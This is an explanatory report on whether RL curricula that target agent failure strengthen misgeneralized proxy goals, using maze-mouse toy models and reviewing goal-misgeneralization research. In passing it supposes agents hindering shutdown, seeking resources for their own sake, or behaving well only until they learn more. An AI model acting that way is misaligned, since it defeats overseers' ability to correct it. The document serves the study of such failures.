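# Whether failure-targeted curricula make agents more competent pursuers of proxy goals

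## Agents, training levels, proxy goals and curricula that target failure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment where certain outcomes earn it a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it earns more. Agents that practise in a single situation tend to memorize it, so researchers train them on large collections of varied situations. Some methods, called failure-targeted curricula in this report, automatically keep finding or building situations where the agent still falls short. Their inventors wanted agents that cope with situations they have never met. But an agent can cope well and still pursue the wrong goal, and few studies have looked at how these curricula affect such an agent.

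### Levels, return and regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The mouse received a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no other reward. In the relevant training runs, the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner.

A level is one concrete maze, with its walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. The mouse's policy is the rule by which it acts: for every position in every level, the policy gives a probability to each available move. Training changes the policy and leaves the mazes' rules alone. The mouse's return in a level is the sum of the rewards it collects in one attempt, or episode, with a discount on late rewards. A reward that arrives at time step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is a number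 a little below 1. Averaged over chance, the policy $\pi$ in the level $\theta$ has the return

$$V(\pi;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, cheese at step 20 is worth about 0.82 and cheese at step 40 about 0.67, so the mouse gets more discounted reward by reaching the cheese sooner.

Regret is the best return that any policy could get in the level minus the return that the mouse actually gets there:

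$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

If the shortest route takes 20 steps and the mouse needs 40, its regret is about 0.15. If it never arrives, its regret is 0.82. If walls seal off the cheese, no policy can earn anything, so the regret is zero however the mouse behaves. A low return can therefore come from a bad policy or an unsolvable level, but high regret comes only from a bad policy.

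### True goals, proxy goals and the levels that separate them

In this literature, a goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. The true goal is the one that the training reward expresses and the designer intends, here "go to the cheese". A proxy goal is a different goal that rewards nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in some new situations. For the mouse, the obvious proxy is "go to the top-left corner". Training never rewards the mouse for reaching the corner itself. Saying that a mouse pursues the corner means that it acts as if reaching the corner were rewarded. This describes its behaviour and leaves open what goes on inside its neural network.

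Training can only push the mouse away from the proxy goal in levels where pursuing the proxy can lose it reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing, since the fastest route to the corner is also the fastest route to the cheese. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets less than the best return under the true goal. If the cheese is at the bottom right, for example, a mouse that runs to the top-left corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy goal but gets no reward under the true goal. Moving the cheese out of the corner does not always make a level distinguishing. If every shortest route to the corner passes over the cheese, or if walls make the cheese unreachable,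 the mouse still loses no reward by heading for the corner.

If one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return, because no return exceeds 1. Real training processes end slightly short of the optimum, so they can easily produce this mouse.

When such a mouse then meets mazes with the cheese in other places, it shows goal misgeneralization, meaning that it keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the true one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Their conference slides include an example of capability failure from the video game CoinRun, in which they corrupted what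 the agent saw by changing the picture's contrast.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known case of an agent learning the wrong goal also comes from CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin worth 10 points, the only thing that earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out what it was heading for, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran straight through and kept going right, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". It still missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so the coin had some influence on its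 behaviour.

A program generated the CoinRun levels with endlessly different layouts. This variety taught the agent to handle new terrain but did not separate the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues report that goal generalization was "greatly improved" when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and that larger shares helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the stronger claim that 2% prevented the failure, and point out that nobody had tried a smaller share in that experiment. The figure comes from one game and one kind of agent, but the large effect of so few levels explains the interest in training methods that decide which levels an agent sees.

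### Domain randomization

The simplest such method, domain randomization, draws each batch of levels from a fixed distribution and updates the policy on the agent's results. It maximizes the average return over that distribution. If the designer's level generator moves the cheese in one maze out of a thousand, the mouse gets such mazes at that same rate throughout training, no matter how often it fails in them.

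*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different problem. Randomly scattered blocks seldom line up into walls, so an agent trained on them rarely meets anything like a real maze. A second program, the adversary, could instead design levels that minimize the agent's return, but the easiest way to do that is to put the goal out of reach, and the agent learns nothing from impossible levels. Dennis and colleagues therefore proposed rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret, which is zero in an impossible level. They called the general problem of automatically adapting training levels to the agent "unsupervised environment design".

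### Three curricula that select levels by regret

Regret depends on the best possible return, which nobody knows outside small toy problems. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret by using a second agent. In each round, the adversary lays out a level, and the agent in training (the protagonist) and the second agent (the antagonist) each play it several times. The estimate of regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The learning algorithm then adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this gap and the protagonist to close it. A maze that neither agent can solve, or that both solve easily, gives the adversary no reward. The adversary has to look for levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not, and these levels become more complex as the protagonist improves.

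The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both mice always run to the corner, they get the same return in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so PAIRED scores that maze at zero even though the true regret is large. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a related weakness in a car-racing game, where the adversary often settled on simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

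Jiang and colleagues curated levels instead of constructing them. Their method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a limited buffer of levels, each with an estimate of the agent's regret. At every step, the method randomly chooses whether to test a new level or train on a stored one. To test a level, it draws one from an ordinary random generator, lets the agent play it without learning from the attempt, and stores the level if the estimated regret is high enough. To train, it picks a level from the buffer, favouring those with high estimates, lets the agent play it, and updates both the policy and the estimate. A maze with displaced cheese might turn up only once in a thousand draws, but once it is in the buffer, the mouse can train on it repeatedly for as long as the estimate stays high.

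The method is called "robust" to distinguish it from an earlier version, which also trained on the fresh random levels. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the agent and a curator with access to true regret reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, then the agent has the smallest worst-case regret that any policy could have. PAIRED has this same property, called minimax regret, at its own equilibrium. Training partly on random levels weakens the guarantee. With returns between 0 and 1 and a tenth of the training on random levels, their bound allows the worst-case regret to be up to 0.2 above the minimum. They therefore advise against training on the random levels, even though the agent then learns from less data. Actual training runs may not reach an equilibrium, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

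Replay can only repeat levels that the generator has supplied. ACCEL, introduced by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds a source of new levels. After the agent has trained on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to it, tests the agent on the result without training, and keeps the edited level if the estimated regret is high. The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that editing one useful maze leads to others. In their experiments, the mazes began as empty rooms and grew steadily more intricate as edits added or removed blocks and moved the goal. The choice of allowed edits matters a good deal for the mouse, because moving the cheese can turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, while rearranging only the walls mostly produces harder routes to the same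 corner.

Both buffer methods need an estimate of regret without an antagonist. One common score, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which an episode turned out better than the agent predicted. Another, MaxMC, subtracts the return the agent now predicts in a level from the highest return it has ever had there. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these scores on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. MaxMC did not correlate with how much the agent could learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded there. Positive value loss did a little better but was so noisy that it also prioritized solved levels. Curricula that aim to target failure may therefore not do so in a given training run.

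Rutherford and colleagues instead score levels by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in the level. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. In their tests, which measured skill, learnability worked better than the regret estimates. But a mouse that has learned the wrong goal and always goes to the corner has $p = 0$ in a maze where the cheese is far from its path. Learnability therefore scores that maze zero, while exact regret would give it one of the highest scores.

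### Automatic domain randomization

A related method, automatic domain randomization, expands the range of training environments when the agent succeeds rather than targeting its failures. OpenAI introduced it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) to train a robot hand in simulation for use in the real world. In ordinary domain randomization, engineers had to set the range of each varying quantity, such as friction or cube size, by hand. The automatic version starts from a single environment. It repeatedly fixes one quantity at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random from theirs, and measures the agent's performance. If average performance over enough trials rises above a high threshold, that edge moves outward by a set step. If it falls below a low threshold, the edge moves back in.

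The range thus grows only to the edge of the agent's ability. Suppose one of the quantities were the cheese's distance from the corner, starting at zero. The corner-seeking mouse would succeed at zero, so the range would widen. The mouse would then begin to fail, and the range would shrink again, unless the brief exposure had already changed where the mouse goes. A regret-based buffer with accurate scores would keep the levels that this rule removes.

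### Which of these methods are still in use

In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) tested fourteen curricula, including domain randomization, PAIRED, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, on five simulated four-legged robots. For each of the 20 combinations of robot and test set, they identified a top group of methods that were not significantly worse than the best. A terrain curriculum long familiar in robotics, which moves the robot to harder or easier terrain depending on its success, did best, appearing in 13 top groups. ACCEL was in 11. Domain randomization over the full range of terrain was in none, and PAIRED was in a top group for only one robot, where all fourteen methods scored about the same on the easier random levels.

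In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) compare their new method with domain randomization, prioritized level replay and ACCEL. They treat ACCEL as the strongest replay method and borrow positive value loss for their own scoring. PAIRED is now mainly a point of reference for newer methods, such as the one in *PACE* (2026). Automatic domain randomization is used in robotics. *ADEPT* (2026) applies it to robot manipulation and advances the ranges whenever the success rate passes a threshold.

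These comparisons measure task success in settings without a planted proxy goal, so they cannot show which goal the agents were pursuing. Regret cannot show this either. The corner-seeking mouse has high regret in a twisting maze with the cheese in the corner, because it gets lost, and in a simple maze with the cheese elsewhere, because it goes to the wrong place. The mouse needs better navigation in the first maze and a different goal in the second, but a curriculum based only on scores may select either. Repeated training on the levels where an agent falls short may expose and correct a wrong goal, or it may leave the goal unchanged and improve only the skills used to pursue it.

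## What it means to pursue a wrong goal more competently

Suppose a mouse always heads for the top-left corner and gets there in half of its mazes. After more training, it gets there in nine mazes out of ten. It still heads for the same corner but is better at finding the way. A single score for how well it handles new mazes would not separate its skill at navigating from its choice of destination.

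### Robustness with two axes

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) divides robustness into two axes, "capabilities" and "alignment". A capability failure is a failure on the first axis, and goal misgeneralization is a failure on the second. Researchers usually treat robustness as one number, the difference between a system's performance in training conditions and its performance outside them. Both kinds of failure lower the score on the training objective, so researchers cannot distinguish them using that number alone.

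Mikulik argued that robust capabilities are good only insofar as the system's objective matches the intended one. He thought it may be better for some systems to be totally confused in a new situation than to pursue the wrong objective competently. His example was an agent that might hinder people's attempts to shut it down because its skills extend to that situation.

He also conceded that neither axis had an obvious measure, and readers of *2-D Robustness* debated in the comments whether behaviour can be divided into skill and goal at all. An observer who assumes that a clumsy planner plans perfectly will infer the wrong goal. If a mouse gets stuck in a dead end on its way to the cheese, for example, the observer would conclude that it was skilfully seeking dead ends. The reply was that researchers rarely have to rely on behaviour alone. They can, for instance, retrain the system a little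 and see whether it then succeeds.

### Three definitions of the failure

The formal definition from Langosco and colleagues combines low reward with a statistical test for goal-directed behaviour. The test compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what happened in an episode. On the "agent" explanation, the behaviour aims at some reward function $R$, and trajectories that earn more of that reward are typically more probable. On the "device" explanation, some rule $d$ produces the behaviour without aiming at anything. Averaging over the possible reward functions and rules, each with a prior weight $\eta$, gives

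$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories.

Langosco and colleagues tried this test in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. One policy kept going to the square where the goal had been in training. The test gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A third policy, which had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started anywhere else, got a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and sensible prior weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

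Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

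Their simplest example is an assistant that books flights for a user, Alice, by giving weights to cost, number of stops and night flying. Alice dislikes all three, and the weights −1, −5 and −3 describe her preferences. But her few past choices fit the weights 1, −5 and 2 equally well, and an assistant using them prefers expensive night flights. It then books the worst flight for her from a new list. It still counts as capable of booking the right flight, because anyone could correct it just by changing its weights. No change of weights would make it find the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no input for that.

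Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured pursuit of the proxy goal more directly. After training, they scored their policies again in distinguishing levels, this time by the proxy goal, so that the mouse earned 1 for first reaching the corner. They also checked that the policies still did well in non-distinguishing levels. If a policy passes that check and earns a low true return but a high proxy return in distinguishing levels, it has kept its skills and is using them to pursue the proxy goal.

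These definitions agree about a skilled mouse that could easily learn to go to the cheese but runs to the corner. They differ about a mouse whose network has no input showing where the cheese is. This second mouse is goal-directed, earns little true reward and has a high proxy return, so it meets the conditions of Langosco and colleagues and shows the sign that Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for. But quick tuning could not teach it to go to cheese it cannot detect, so Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability.

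A mouse that heads for the corner but reaches it only half the time is also a doubtful case of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues wanted their examples to show a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task, which this mouse doesn't achieve. If training improved only its navigation, the mouse would become a clear example while still heading for the same corner.

To find out whether a curriculum makes an agent better at pursuing a proxy goal, researchers need a graded measure. Proxy return is one, but it can rise either because the agent is more skilled at reaching the proxy or because it pursues the proxy more often.

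### A model with skill and proxy share

A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not taken from these papers, shows how the two causes combine. Let skill, $k$, be the probability that the mouse reaches whatever target it heads for. Let the proxy share, $g$, be the fraction of distinguishing levels in which it heads for the proxy target. If each target is worth 1 under its own goal, then in distinguishing levels

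$$\text{proxy return} \approx g\,k, \qquad \text{true return} \approx (1-g)\,k.$$

This ignores discounting and assumes that the mouse pursues one target per episode and never reaches the other by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built one environment that fits these assumptions quite well, a maze with a piece of cheese and a dish, where the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either. Their corner maze fits less well because the episode continues after the mouse reaches the corner, so it can then fetch the cheese and earn both returns.

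The table starts with an unskilled mouse that mostly pursues the proxy and shows three possible results of further training.

| | Proxy share $g$ | Skill $k$ | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Only skill improves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Skill improves, goal partly corrected | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Skill improves, goal mostly corrected | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

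When only skill improves, the true return rises from 0.05 to 0.09, although the mouse heads for the wrong place as often as before. A higher true return in distinguishing levels is therefore not enough to show that the goal has improved. Proxy return can also mislead, because it can rise even when the goal improves. With the goal partly corrected, the mouse chooses the proxy target much less often, but its proxy return rises from 0.45 to 0.54 because it reaches the target more reliably when it does.

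With this gain in skill, proxy return falls only if $0.9\,g < 0.45$, which means $g$ has to drop below 0.5. In general, proxy return falls only if the proxy share shrinks by a larger factor than skill grows. The more a curriculum improves skill, the further it has to shift the goal before the agent reaches the proxy target less often.

### Frequency, breadth and harm

When people say an agent has become more competent at a proxy goal, they often mean only that it reaches the proxy target more frequently. Proxy return measures this directly, and it rises in two of the three outcomes in the table.

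The claim can also mean that the agent pursues the proxy in more kinds of situation. A mouse might reach the corner no more often in ordinary mazes but now also reach it in mazes full of dead ends. A test set without such mazes would not show the change. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to follow a partner through an obstacle course. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. If broader training had taught it to cope with an inverted view, it would presumably have followed a misleading partner there too. Goal misgeneralization requires some breadth of skill. Langosco and colleagues list training diverse enough to produce robust capabilities as a prerequisite.

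Finally, the claim can mean that the agent's pursuit of the proxy does more harm. In the maze, the mouse earns nothing whether it gets lost or sits in the corner, so getting better at reaching the corner doesn't reduce its reward under the true goal. Other environments penalize the wrong target. The agent with the partner had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and lost reward for each wrong visit. When it followed a partner that took the spheres in a bad order, it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

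The model can include such penalties. If reaching the proxy target costs $c$ under the true goal, the true return becomes

$$(1-g)\,k - c\,g\,k = k\,\big(1-(1+c)\,g\big).$$

With $c = 1$, the mouse in the first row of the table has a true return of −0.40. Raising its skill to 0.9 without changing its goal lowers the true return to −0.72. More skill makes the true return worse whenever $g$ is greater than $1/(1+c)$. This threshold is one half in this example and is lower when the penalty is larger.

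In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, greater competence caused the damage during training. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first it moved randomly and rarely chopped, so trees stayed plentiful and any improvement at chopping increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down even the last few trees and destroyed most of its forests. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to spare trees when they were scarce. In a version where an empty forest never grew back, the agent also wiped out the trees and could not recover. The amount of harm thus depended on the environment as well as on the agent's skill and goal.

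### Where one skill and one proxy share are not enough

In the model, an agent heads for either the true target or the proxy target. The agent's behavior is harder to classify in Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, where it earned reward only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while testing had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

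An agent with the right goal would also collect keys in this game, up to the number of chests it can open. It might pick up several in one detour if that let it open later chests sooner. Heading for a key is therefore weak evidence of the agent's goal until it has enough keys for those chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, found it difficult to define the proxy goal exactly and reported the average number of keys the agent was carrying. Their test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys has probably collected too many. But an agent that pursues chests and is bad at finding them will also carry its keys for longer, so the average partly reflects skill.

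An agent's goal can also depend on the situation. In Shah and colleagues' monster game, the agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points, but a monster that ran into a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. But it did not ignore apples, so its goal lay somewhere between "prefer shields when monsters are present" and "always prefer shields". Training on 100-step episodes was enough to correct this behavior.

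The proxy share in this game has to come from the period after the monsters are gone, because shields are worth collecting until then. An agent that is better at destroying monsters spends more of the episode in that period, when its wrong goal reduces its reward.

An average proxy share can hide such a pattern. A mouse with $g = 0.5$ might choose between corner and cheese at random, or it might always go to nearby cheese and never to distant cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for these patterns by testing individual policies on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square but different cheese positions. Policies from stronger curricula did well at more of these positions but still had blind spots. The mouse might not head for the cheese in a blind spot, or it might be unable to find its way there, and the return is low in both cases.

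Different parts of one agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent's network had one part that chose its moves and another, the critic, that predicted its future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level and that the coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. Yet the part that chose the moves took the agent straight through the wall when it could, so a proxy share based on behaviour describes only that part of the network.

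The model's single $k$ is also a simplification, because an agent may be better at reaching one target than the other. Suppose a mouse heads for the corner half the time and for cheese elsewhere the other half. It reaches the corner with probability 0.9 and the cheese with probability 0.3, so its proxy return is 0.45 and its true return is 0.15. Anyone who assumed a single skill would calculate the proxy share as 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, instead of the correct 0.5. If the mouse then learned to reach the cheese with probability 0.9 as well, the calculated share would fall to 0.5. Its goal would seem to have improved, although it headed for the corner as often as before.

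Training in which the cheese is nearly always in the corner naturally produces unequal skills like these. Practice on increasingly winding routes to that corner makes the mouse better at getting there, and some of this skill may carry over to finding cheese in other places.

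## The argument that such training strengthens a wrong goal

The worry is that failure-targeted curricula could make agents in general more skilled but leave their goals wrong, as winding routes to one corner do with the mouse. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) state this reasoning most clearly in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. Their argument concerns learning agents in general, so the case against curricula needs further premises.

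### A planner with a biased reward model

Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two models it has learned from experience. A world model predicts which state will follow an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent generates many possible sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, adds up the predicted rewards along the way, and acts on the sequence with the highest total. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, works this way.

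A better world model would normally help a planning agent cope with new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

In an invented example of this, a mouse plans its route through a maze with the cheese at the bottom right. In training, nearly all the cheese was in the top-left corner, so the mouse's reward model predicts 1 for reaching that corner and only 0.5 for reaching cheese anywhere else. In this maze, the true rewards are 0 for the top-left corner and 1 for the cheese. The mouse scores each route by multiplying its predicted chance of arriving by the predicted reward, without discounting. After further training, its world model predicts these chances correctly.

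| Route | Early predicted chance | Early score | Later (correct) chance | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route to the cheese | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Long route to the cheese | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Route to the corner | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

At first, the mouse takes the short route to the cheese, which works half the time, so its average true return is 0.5. With the accurate world model, it goes to the corner instead, so its true return falls to 0 and its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.9. If the reward model had been correct, the same improvement in the world model would have moved the mouse from the short route to the long route and raised its true return from 0.5 to 0.9.

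Training on mazes with the cheese in the corner can keep improving the world model without ever revealing the error in the reward model, because the mouse expects a reward of 1 in the corner and gets it. A maze with the cheese elsewhere can reveal the error, and training can then correct it.

### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished in 2018 between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, perhaps erratically. In a malign failure, it remains competent but applies its abilities to an unintended goal. Christiano thought benign failures could still be disastrous when the stakes were high, just as human incompetence can be, but that they did not systematically work against what people value. He admitted that the distinction isn't always clear. If a system's estimate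 of people's preferences is slightly wrong, and it then searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits that estimate, the small mistake can have systematic effects.

Christiano listed adversarial training as a possible remedy. In this method, a second program searches for inputs that make the system fail, and the system then trains on them. Failure-targeted curricula resemble this method. Christiano expected the search to miss some failures because the real world is far more complex than any training procedure, but he did not suggest that the training would strengthen a wrong goal.

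Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues came closer to the present argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They studied learned systems that search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It then enters mazes with blue doors and with red objects that aren't doors. It may navigate reliably to the blue doors, or just as reliably to the red objects, in which case its abilities have generalized but its objective has not.

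They also describe an agent with a wrong objective that behaves well in training only because it makes mistakes. Their example is a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and falsely believes that the dirt it cleans up ceases to exist. It cleans well until it learns more about the world. Similarly, the mouse in the table went to the cheese only because it underestimated its chance of reaching the corner.

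Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the broader claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that some AI system will eventually become very capable in areas far outside its training, and that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will then break down. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection for passing on genes gave apes hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, but kept enjoying good food and invented condoms.

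### The five premises

Applied to failure-targeted curricula, these ideas yield an argument with five premises:

1. Some wrong goal survives training.
2. The curriculum mostly improves skills that would serve any goal.
3. Those skills carry over to new situations and remain available to the wrong goal.
4. Training does not correct the goal as skill grows.
5. A skilled agent with a wrong goal does more harm than a clumsy one.

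In the model with skill $k$ and proxy share $g$, the first four premises mean that $k$ rises in new distinguishing levels while $g$ stays above zero and roughly constant, so proxy return, $gk$, must rise. Only the further conclusion that the agent has become more dangerous requires the premise about harm.

### How a wrong goal could survive

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training often contains too little information to single out the intended objective from the many that fit equally well. Sometimes the information is there but training still can't use it. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent earns reward for the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants light both press the button as often as they can.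 Because training rewards behaviour, it favours neither agent.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a proxy can save an agent computation. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. More complex environments offer more possible proxies and let agents save more computation by using them, so Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that training in such environments may push agents towards proxies, though they report no experiment on this. If they are right, a curriculum that makes levels steadily more complex could encourage proxy goals as well as skill.

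One objection is that varied training breaks the link between proxy and reward. In CoinRun, including a small share of levels with randomly placed coins greatly improved the agent's goal. Ngo and colleagues agree that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, but they think some might remain. Acquiring resources, for example, helps with so many real tasks that training might consistently reward it, and an agent could come to pursue resources for their own sake. A maze designer can list the likely proxies and separate each one from the cheese, but nobody has a complete list for an agent that works on many real tasks. The premise that the proxy stays linked to reward may therefore hold for such an agent even if it is false for a well-designed maze.

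### A curriculum may train the goal too

If most available levels are non-distinguishing, most of what an agent can learn from them is skill. The mouse learns to avoid dead ends and find short routes, which would help it reach any target. The second premise is that a curriculum mostly teaches skills like these.

But as the mouse becomes more skilled, a curriculum that selects levels by exact regret more strongly favours the levels that could correct its goal. In the simple model, the mouse's regret is about $1-k$ in a non-distinguishing level and $1-(1-g)k$ in a distinguishing one. With a skill $k$ of 0.5 and a proxy share $g$ of 0.9, these are 0.50 and 0.95, so regret is about twice as high in the distinguishing level. If skill rises to 0.9 and the goal stays the same, they become 0.10 and 0.91, and regret is about nine times as high in the distinguishing level.

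This tendency can fail in several ways. The level generator may never move the cheese. The score may not detect the failure, as happens in PAIRED when both agents run to the corner. Or the curriculum may keep producing harder mazes with the cheese in the corner, so that the mouse's skill stays near 0.5 in the newest mazes even as it improves in the old ones. Regret in non-distinguishing levels then stays high, and those levels keep competing for training time. Only experiments with particular generators and scores can show how often the tendency fails.

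### Agents without a separate goal

The planner argument assumes that one part of the agent predicts the world and another evaluates it, but many agents have no such division. The mouse's network might contain only a large set of reflexes, such as "turn up or left at a junction", which together take it to the corner. Improving those reflexes would not improve a world model that some other goal could use.

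Hubinger and colleagues accept that a system can serve a purpose without pursuing a goal, as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. They thought that many machine learning systems of the time did better when most of the optimization happened during training, which would leave a network of finely tuned rules of thumb. Ngo and colleagues leave open how much agents without an explicit planner plan internally. They cite experiments in which such agents showed signs of planning on problems harder than those in training. They also cite experiments in which agents learned to predict the results of their actions in a simple car-racing game without being trained to.

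Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect more planning as training becomes more varied. They imagine a training process with a total effort $P$, which it can spend in two ways. It can tune the agent's behaviour for each of $N$ kinds of level, or it can build an agent that searches for good actions itself. If an agent that does an amount $x$ of its own search costs $f(x)$ to build, the effort that goes into good behaviour in each kind of level is

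$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With two kinds of level, the best choice is $x=1$, and training supplies 49.5 of the 50.5 units of effort in each. With twenty kinds, the best choice is $x=10$, so the whole budget goes into building the search ability and the agent supplies all the effort in each level.

If this is right, training on very diverse levels could produce agents that resemble the planner even if nobody designed them to. But the formula assumes that each kind of level needs a completely different policy. Mazes have a lot in common, and a buffer full of slight variations on a few mazes adds little variety. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

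The argument may hold even if the mouse has no planner. Suppose that its skills are tied to the target it practised reaching, so that it has learned to find the corner but not to find its way around in general. This counts against the claim that its skills would serve whatever goal it had, and the mouse would be no better at reaching cheese elsewhere if its goal later improved. But it could still use those skills to reach the corner. A more serious problem for the premise that skills carry over is that the learned reflexes might fail altogether in new mazes, in which case the mouse would not pursue the corner competently there either.

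### Whether correction keeps pace with skill

Soares expects abilities and goals to develop differently. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and act effectively, so systems tend to converge on similar abilities. Those abilities can serve many different goals, and he sees no comparable pull towards the goal that the developers intended.

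One reader of Soares's post replied that evolution is an imperfect analogy because it selects behaviour directly, while a model-based AI system learns its world model and its reward function separately. The reader expected this separation to make alignment generalize better, though not nearly well enough to solve the problem. The separation makes the planner argument clear, but it also gives training a direct way to correct the goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a system learns to predict reward directly, training favours accurate predictions even where a wrong prediction would have led to good behaviour. They add that the predictions remain uncertain in situations unlike those in training.

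Hubinger and colleagues also expect some systems to become competent at pursuing proxies first and then "possibly" to become better aligned. They reason that an agent pursuing a proxy has to model how its actions affect the proxy. An agent that pursues the true goal by way of the proxy also has to model how the proxy affects the true goal, which is useful only once the first model works. This order of development supports the argument only if training ends, or runs out of levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, before this better alignment develops. If training continues, the proxy goal could be temporary. Experiments are needed to measure how often goals learned early persist.

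A more capable agent may be better at working out what its designers want, but Ngo and colleagues reply that understanding the intended goal does not make an agent adopt it. The training algorithm shapes the agent's goals by favouring whatever reduces the training loss, with some bias towards simple solutions. If an agent had both an intended and an unintended goal, and the two fit the training equally well, training would not push it to give up the unintended one, however well it understood the difference.

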